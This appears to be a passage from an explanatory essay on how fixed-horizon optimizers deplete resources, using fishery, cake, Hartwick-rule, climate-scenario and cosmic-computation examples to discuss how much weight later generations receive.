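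A fishery that lasts only one year would help with this, because the agent would have no earlier choice to repeat and no later harvest to plan for. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses common-pool games of one to five rounds, in which the model is told what rule its partner follows, and records earnings separately from changes in the stock. An agent that understood the rules of a one-year fishery and still left fish in the water would be giving up part of its score.

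## What later generations would inherit

A fleet that takes the last fish in year ten still leaves behind old boats, charts and unpaid bills. Kenneth Arrow and his co-authors use the term "productive base" for the manufactured, human and natural capital a society has at any time, together with its knowledge and institutions. A finite-horizon optimizer runs down the parts of this base that use wears out, if using them before the end date serves its objective, and leaves the other parts intact.

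| Kind | What remains at the end date |
|---|---|
| Oil, ore or cake that is worth using | Nothing |
| Deposits that cost more to extract than they earn | All of them |
| Living stocks | Whatever costs too much to catch, which may be too little to recover |
| Boats and buildings | Most of them, with repairs overdue |
| Skills | Those of people who trained early enough |
| Knowledge | Almost all of it |
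| Debts and waste | As much as the optimizer can pass on |

Suppose the fleet with harvesting costs stops at 20 units of fish. To restore the bay, its successors have to close it for six years and accept a reduced catch in the seventh. After costs, they lose about 97 units, while the fleet gained only 32 by fishing the stock down from 80 units to 20. This assumes the fish can recover. Some animals can't find mates when they are scarce, so their numbers keep falling even if nobody hunts them. If these fish die out whenever fewer than 25 units remain, the 20 units left are worth nothing to anyone.

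Knowledge survives because reading a chart doesn't use it up. But making new charts is an investment, so the fleet stops making them as the end date approaches, just as it stops building hatcheries. Charts of the fishing grounds are also of little use if the bay has no fish left.

Dumping waste brings a gain now and losses later, the reverse of investing in a hatchery. Suppose a fleet that counts only catches through year ten can pay 1 unit a year to dispose of its used oil safely, or dump it and lose 0.3 units from every later year's catch. In year six, dumping would lose the fleet 1.2 units over the four remaining years, so it pays for disposal. From year seven on, it dumps. By year ten it is 2.2 units better off than if it had kept paying for disposal, and its successors lose 1.2 units every year. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky 1997) gives the example of nuclear waste,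 where safe disposal costs money today and may bring benefits only after fifty to a hundred years.

Debts are harder to pass on than waste, because a lender has to agree to the loan, while the people who will live with the waste don't have to agree to the dumping. A lender who expects the bay to be empty in year eleven won't lend against its future catch unless others, such as taxpayers, must repay the loan.

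### The price of the last harvest

In the fishery without harvesting costs, the fleet gains 80 units once, while its successors lose 20 units every year. Their total loss exceeds the fleet's gain after four years, and after a hundred years it reaches 2,000 units, 25 times the gain.

The ten-year objective gives no weight to losses from year ten onward, while a planner who discounts them still counts all of them. At β = 0.9, the discounted losses add up to 180 units, a little over twice the gain. They are about 16 times the gain at β = 0.985 and about 250 times at β = 0.999.

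An optimizer with a fixed end date gives no weight to people who depend on the bay after that date, whether there are a billion of them or a single village. Its objective treats a world in which they starve and a world in which they flourish as equally good. Discounting also gives less weight to people further in the future, but a large enough number of them can make up for the delay. With β = 0.9 per year, a harm to about 38,000 people a hundred years from now counts as much as the same harm to one person today.

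### When the present dictates

Yet discounting also fails a fairness test that Chichilnisky (1996) proposed in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*. She calls a ranking of plans a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it puts one plan above another, there is some date after which nothing that happens can change their order.

Suppose each year's utility lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor β is 0.9. Everything after the first 66 years is then worth less than 0.01 in total. If one plan is ahead by 0.01 at that point, nothing that happens later can change which plan ranks higher, even if the leading plan ends in extinction and the other in lasting prosperity.

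Discounting is still milder than a fixed end date. Under discounting, the date after which nothing matters depends on which plans the planner compares, and two plans that are identical for a thousand years can differ in value because of what follows. A ten-year objective would rank them equally. It therefore also fails Chichilnisky's separate requirement that making any one generation better off must improve a plan's ranking.

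Her best-known illustration is exaggerated. She writes that at a 5% discount rate, the world's output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, so preventing the destruction of the earth would be worth about as much as an apartment. But discounting at 5% for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so a yearly output of $30 trillion, roughly the mid-1990s figure, would still be worth about $1.7 billion. It would take nearly 380 years to shrink to the price of an apartment. Her point still holds, because $1.7 billion is very little to pay to save the planet.

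Chichilnisky also rules out the opposite fault, a dictatorship of the future. Ranking plans by their long-run average utility has this fault, because the average doesn't depend on the utility of any finite number of generations, including everyone now alive. Her criterion adds a discounted sum of utilities to a term that gives some weight to the long run. For a finite number of generations, she compares this to using declining weights and then giving extra weight to the last generation, which is much like adding a terminal value. She proves that, under some regularity conditions, only criteria of this form avoid both faults.

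In the fishery example, a fleet with β = 0.7 and no end date takes all the fish in the first year. If its objective also includes the long-run average catch, it has a reason to preserve the stock, but that average is the same however late the recovery comes. So the fleet gains by taking nearly everything, leaving a few fish and waiting for the stock to regrow. It has no best plan, because leaving half as many fish is always slightly better. If the stock can't recover from fewer than 25 units, a fleet that gives the long-run average enough weight leaves 25. Chichilnisky's criterion prevents extinction, but people living in the next few years still find the bay nearly empty. She notes that her criterion differs most strikingly from discounting when decisions are irreversible.

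For a cake, it makes no difference. She cites Geoffrey Heal's proof that it leads to the same plan as discounting, because the highest level of consumption a cake can sustain forever is zero. The plans differ only if people also value the uneaten stock itself, which is the same change of goal that Gale had considered.

### Replacing what is used up

Robert Solow, by contrast, thought of sustainability as fairness between present and future, which need not mean preserving any particular species or wilderness, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Robert Solow on Sustainability* (2023). Chichilnisky reports that he held that a society should not consume humanity's capital but may replace one kind with another. She asks whether it would be sustainable to replace every tree on the planet with equally valuable capital, and observes that many people would object, though many economists would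 not. On Solow's view, emptying the bay is acceptable if the fleet leaves something else worth as much.

According to *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen, 2002), the basic message of Solow's *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973) is that machines can replace raw materials so that running down a mine doesn't harm later generations. Hartwick's *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1976) supplied an investment policy in which a society invests all the rent from its minerals (what they earn beyond the cost of extraction) and consumes the rest of its output. If the society also uses its resources efficiently, and population and technology stay the same, consumption per person remains constant.

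To see how a finite stock can support constant consumption, replace the cake with 100 units of oil that cost nothing to extract. Let yearly output be

K^0.4 · R^0.2,

where K is the stock of machines, 500 units at first, and R is the oil used that year. The exponent 0.2 means that oil earns a fifth of output. In the first year, people use 0.4 units of oil and produce 10 units of goods. They invest 2 in machines and consume 8. The added machines let them produce the same 10 units with slightly less oil the next year. After 250 years they have twice as many machines, use a quarter as much oil per year, and still have half the oil in the ground. They can consume 8 units a year forever.

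This works only because machines are good enough substitutes for oil. If both exponents were 0.2, doubling the number of machines would only halve the oil needed each year, and the total needed over all time would be infinite. If every unit of output required a fixed amount of oil, production would stop when the oil ran out, however many machines there were.

Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) point out that results of this kind practically require a Cobb–Douglas production function, like the formula above. They also find that a constant rate of decay in produced capital threatens constant consumption. In the example, if only 0.4% of the machines wore out each year, replacing them would take all 2 units of investment, so the stock of machines would stop growing while the oil continued to shrink.

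Asheim and colleagues correct two common misunderstandings of the rule. A society that follows it for a while may still be consuming more than it can sustain, because the rule keeps consumption constant only as long as people follow it. The rule also doesn't require substitution. For example, if people have a cake and nothing to invest in, keeping total wealth constant means eating nothing, so consumption stays constant at zero. Substitution determines whether consumption can stay constant at a level above zero.

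Hartwick (1978) extended the result to renewable stocks in *Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity*. If the fleet in year ten invested its extra 80 units at 5% interest to compensate its successors, they would receive 4 units a year instead of 20. Full compensation would require investing 400 units. A finite-horizon fleet invests nothing, because all the returns would come after its end date.

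### How many later people count

In the cake problem, a designer who adds a terminal value takes a position on what the present owes the future, even if they intend only a technical repair. With logarithmic utility and no discounting, the weight φ on the leftovers equals the number of later periods that can each have the same portion as each of the ten days.

| Later periods counted (φ) | Eaten each day for ten days | Left for later |
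|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 990 | 0.1 | 99 |

Choosing φ therefore means choosing how many later people count. If two people live in each of ten later periods and each deserves as much as the present eater, φ should be 20, and everyone gets 3.3 units. Leaving out the terminal value is not neutral either, because it sets φ to zero and so counts no later people.

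Other formulas still involve a choice of how many later periods to count. With square-root utility, the terminal value that gives M later periods equal portions is √(M·s), where s is the stock left. A required final stock of 50 units has the same effect as φ = 10. A discount factor β also implies a count, since φ = β/(1 − β). Climate economists disagreed over yearly factors of 0.985 and 0.999, which correspond to about 66 and 999 later periods.

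Counting every generation equally doesn't solve the problem if there is no last generation. Chichilnisky explains that N generations can each have a weight of 1/N, but every weight falls towards zero as N grows. For the cake, φ then has no upper limit, and the eater's portion shrinks towards nothing. Gale found no best plan for this case.

Defenders of approximate terminal values can reply that many decisions don't depend on exactly how many later years are counted. In the fishery where utility equals the catch, a fleet leaves 80 units whether it counts one year after year ten or a thousand. With logarithmic utility, it leaves about 39 units if it counts one later year, 62.5 if it counts two, 75 if it counts three, and the same amount for any count of four or more. Two designers who disagree about the distant future could therefore agree on how many fish to leave.

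This reply also has a basis in the philosophy of justice. *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (Page, 1982) describes a view that considers each generation's total well-being and discounts later utilities, and notes that its defenders justify discounting on grounds of efficiency rather than justice. As the title suggests, the alternative is to ask what opportunities later generations will have. Krakovna's reward for keeping future tasks possible is similar, because nobody has to say how many people will want to carry out each task.

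The reply is strongest where a small sacrifice keeps a large option open. If the fish can't recover from fewer than 25 units, the fleet gives up 25 units once and saves the fishery for everyone who comes later. But every slice of cake eaten today is gone for good, so there is no threshold above which eating leaves later options intact. A designer who wants to protect options in general must still decide how much present consumption to give up for them, and for a stock that doesn't regrow, that means choosing φ again.

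### Climate scenarios that end in 2100

Climate researchers use models of energy, land and the economy to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal. In 2019, Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues argued in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* that most of the resulting scenarios have a serious weakness because they aim at an outcome for 2100, either directly or through a limit on total emissions over the century, and discount later costs.

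Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide now costs $100, while removing a tonne from the air sixty years later costs $300. At a discount rate of 5%, the later option costs about $16 in today's money, and both have the same effect on total emissions by 2100. A model that minimizes cost therefore delays much of the work. Rogelj and colleagues find that virtually all such scenarios have weaker cuts at first, higher warming in the middle of the century, and large-scale removal of carbon dioxide towards its end. By this logic, a plan that exceeds the 2100 warming limit earlier in the century is better than one that stays within it throughout.

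The 2100 target is a terminal constraint, and it helps. Without it, a model that places no value on the climate after 2100 would cut emissions even less late in the century. But the target constrains the climate only on one date. People alive then will have lived through the extra warming and had to pay for carbon removal, which in many scenarios is still increasing in 2100.

Reversing even a small amount of warming can take decades. Rogelj and colleagues cite an assessed range of 0.2 to 0.7°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. To undo a tenth of a degree, people would have to remove between about 140 and 500 billion tonnes, which would take 14 to 50 years at 10 billion tonnes a year. If the technology turns out to be too expensive or needs too much land, the later generation is left with the warming. Carbon Brief's *How to avoid ‘unfair and risky’ climate change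 scenarios* says that experts widely regard relying on massive removal late in the century as very risky.

Rogelj and colleagues propose limiting peak warming instead. Modellers choose the year in which net emissions reach zero, the total emitted before then, and the amount removed each year afterwards. The total emitted largely determines the peak, so modellers can no longer justify a higher peak by promising later removal, and the discount rate has much less influence on the climate outcome. The researchers tried net-zero dates of 2050, 2060 and 2070, with zero to 11 billion tonnes removed each year afterwards.

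In the paper's model, investment in cutting emissions is markedly lower between 2080 and 2100 in these scenarios than in those that set a target for 2100. Joeri Rogelj told IIASA (2019), the research institute where he worked, that once society is carbon neutral, yearly energy investment is about the same as in a world that had never tackled climate change. The exact amounts come from a single model, but the paper describes the relative differences as more robust.

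A limit on the peak doesn't settle how much one generation should give up for another. Someone still has to choose the peak and decide whether later generations should stabilize the temperature or lower it. The proposal makes these choices explicit instead of leaving them to the discount rate. Some questions about the period after 2100 remain open. Thawing permafrost could still be releasing carbon dioxide then, so people might have to keep removing some just to hold the temperature steady. To avoid "end-point effects" in their own calculations, the modellers ran each optimization at least one time step past the last emissions target.

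### Saving energy for a colder universe

The largest stock in this literature is the energy of the universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, ask when an advanced civilization should use it if the goal is to compute as much as possible. Erasing one bit of information takes energy of at least

k·T·ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of physics. Computers can avoid most erasures, but they can't correct errors indefinitely without them. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it will go on cooling for about 1.4 trillion years. By then, a unit of energy could pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. The mass of the earth alone would support more computation than burning the entire observable universe now.

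Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why astronomers see no aliens, who may be sleeping until the universe is colder. Unlike the eater of the growing cake, they would not wait forever, because the temperature has a lower limit and further delay gains nothing once the universe is near it. Practical limits may make it sensible to start earlier, at around 270 billion years, when the gain would be about 300 million.

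If Sandberg and colleagues are right, an optimizer with a fixed horizon gives up almost all the computation its resources could support. Consider a civilization whose objective covers only the next billion years. The cosmic background cools by less than a tenth in that time, so each computation still takes nearly as much energy as it does today. The energy used for one computation now could power as many as 10³⁰ later ones, but the objective gives no value to anything after a billion years. The outcome would be different if the horizon were measured in experienced time. They note that a civilization might pause itself, and the time it spent paused would not count toward its billion years.

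Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that computers use up negentropy to erase errors, so the calculation is based on the wrong resource. Negentropy is the gap between how disordered matter is and how disordered it could become. A hot object and a cold one together have negentropy, and an engine running between them can power erasures until their temperatures are equal. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the background temperature.

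The universe is still full of such differences, so by their account a civilization loses nothing by computing now, as long as it doesn't push its waste heat irreversibly into the background radiation. Waiting pays only after it has taken control of all accessible matter and used up every difference within it. At that stage, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T),

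where T_R is the temperature of its matter and T that of the background. If the matter is four times as hot as the background, this comes to 1.6. If the civilization waits until the background is a hundred times colder, it comes to 393, or about 240 times as much. A civilization that exploits each small drop in temperature as it happens gains almost nothing from the later cooling, because its matter is never much warmer than its surroundings.

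On this view, the supply of negentropy stays constant if it is stored carefully. A civilization with a fixed horizon can still use it all, but each bit used early leaves only one bit less for later users, so total computation need not fall. The loss is larger if the civilization is wasteful. Releasing heat into the background today destroys the chance to use the colder background later, and a planner with a horizon of a billion years has no reason to avoid that loss.

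Either way, such a planner would also fail to collect matter that only its successors could use. Both papers give reasons for gathering it early. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light could reach about 1,900 times as much mass as a single supercluster of galaxies contains. Much of it lies billions of light years away, so ships sent there would arrive long after the billion years were over. The planner would never launch them, and the expansion of the universe would eventually carry most of that matter permanently out of reach.
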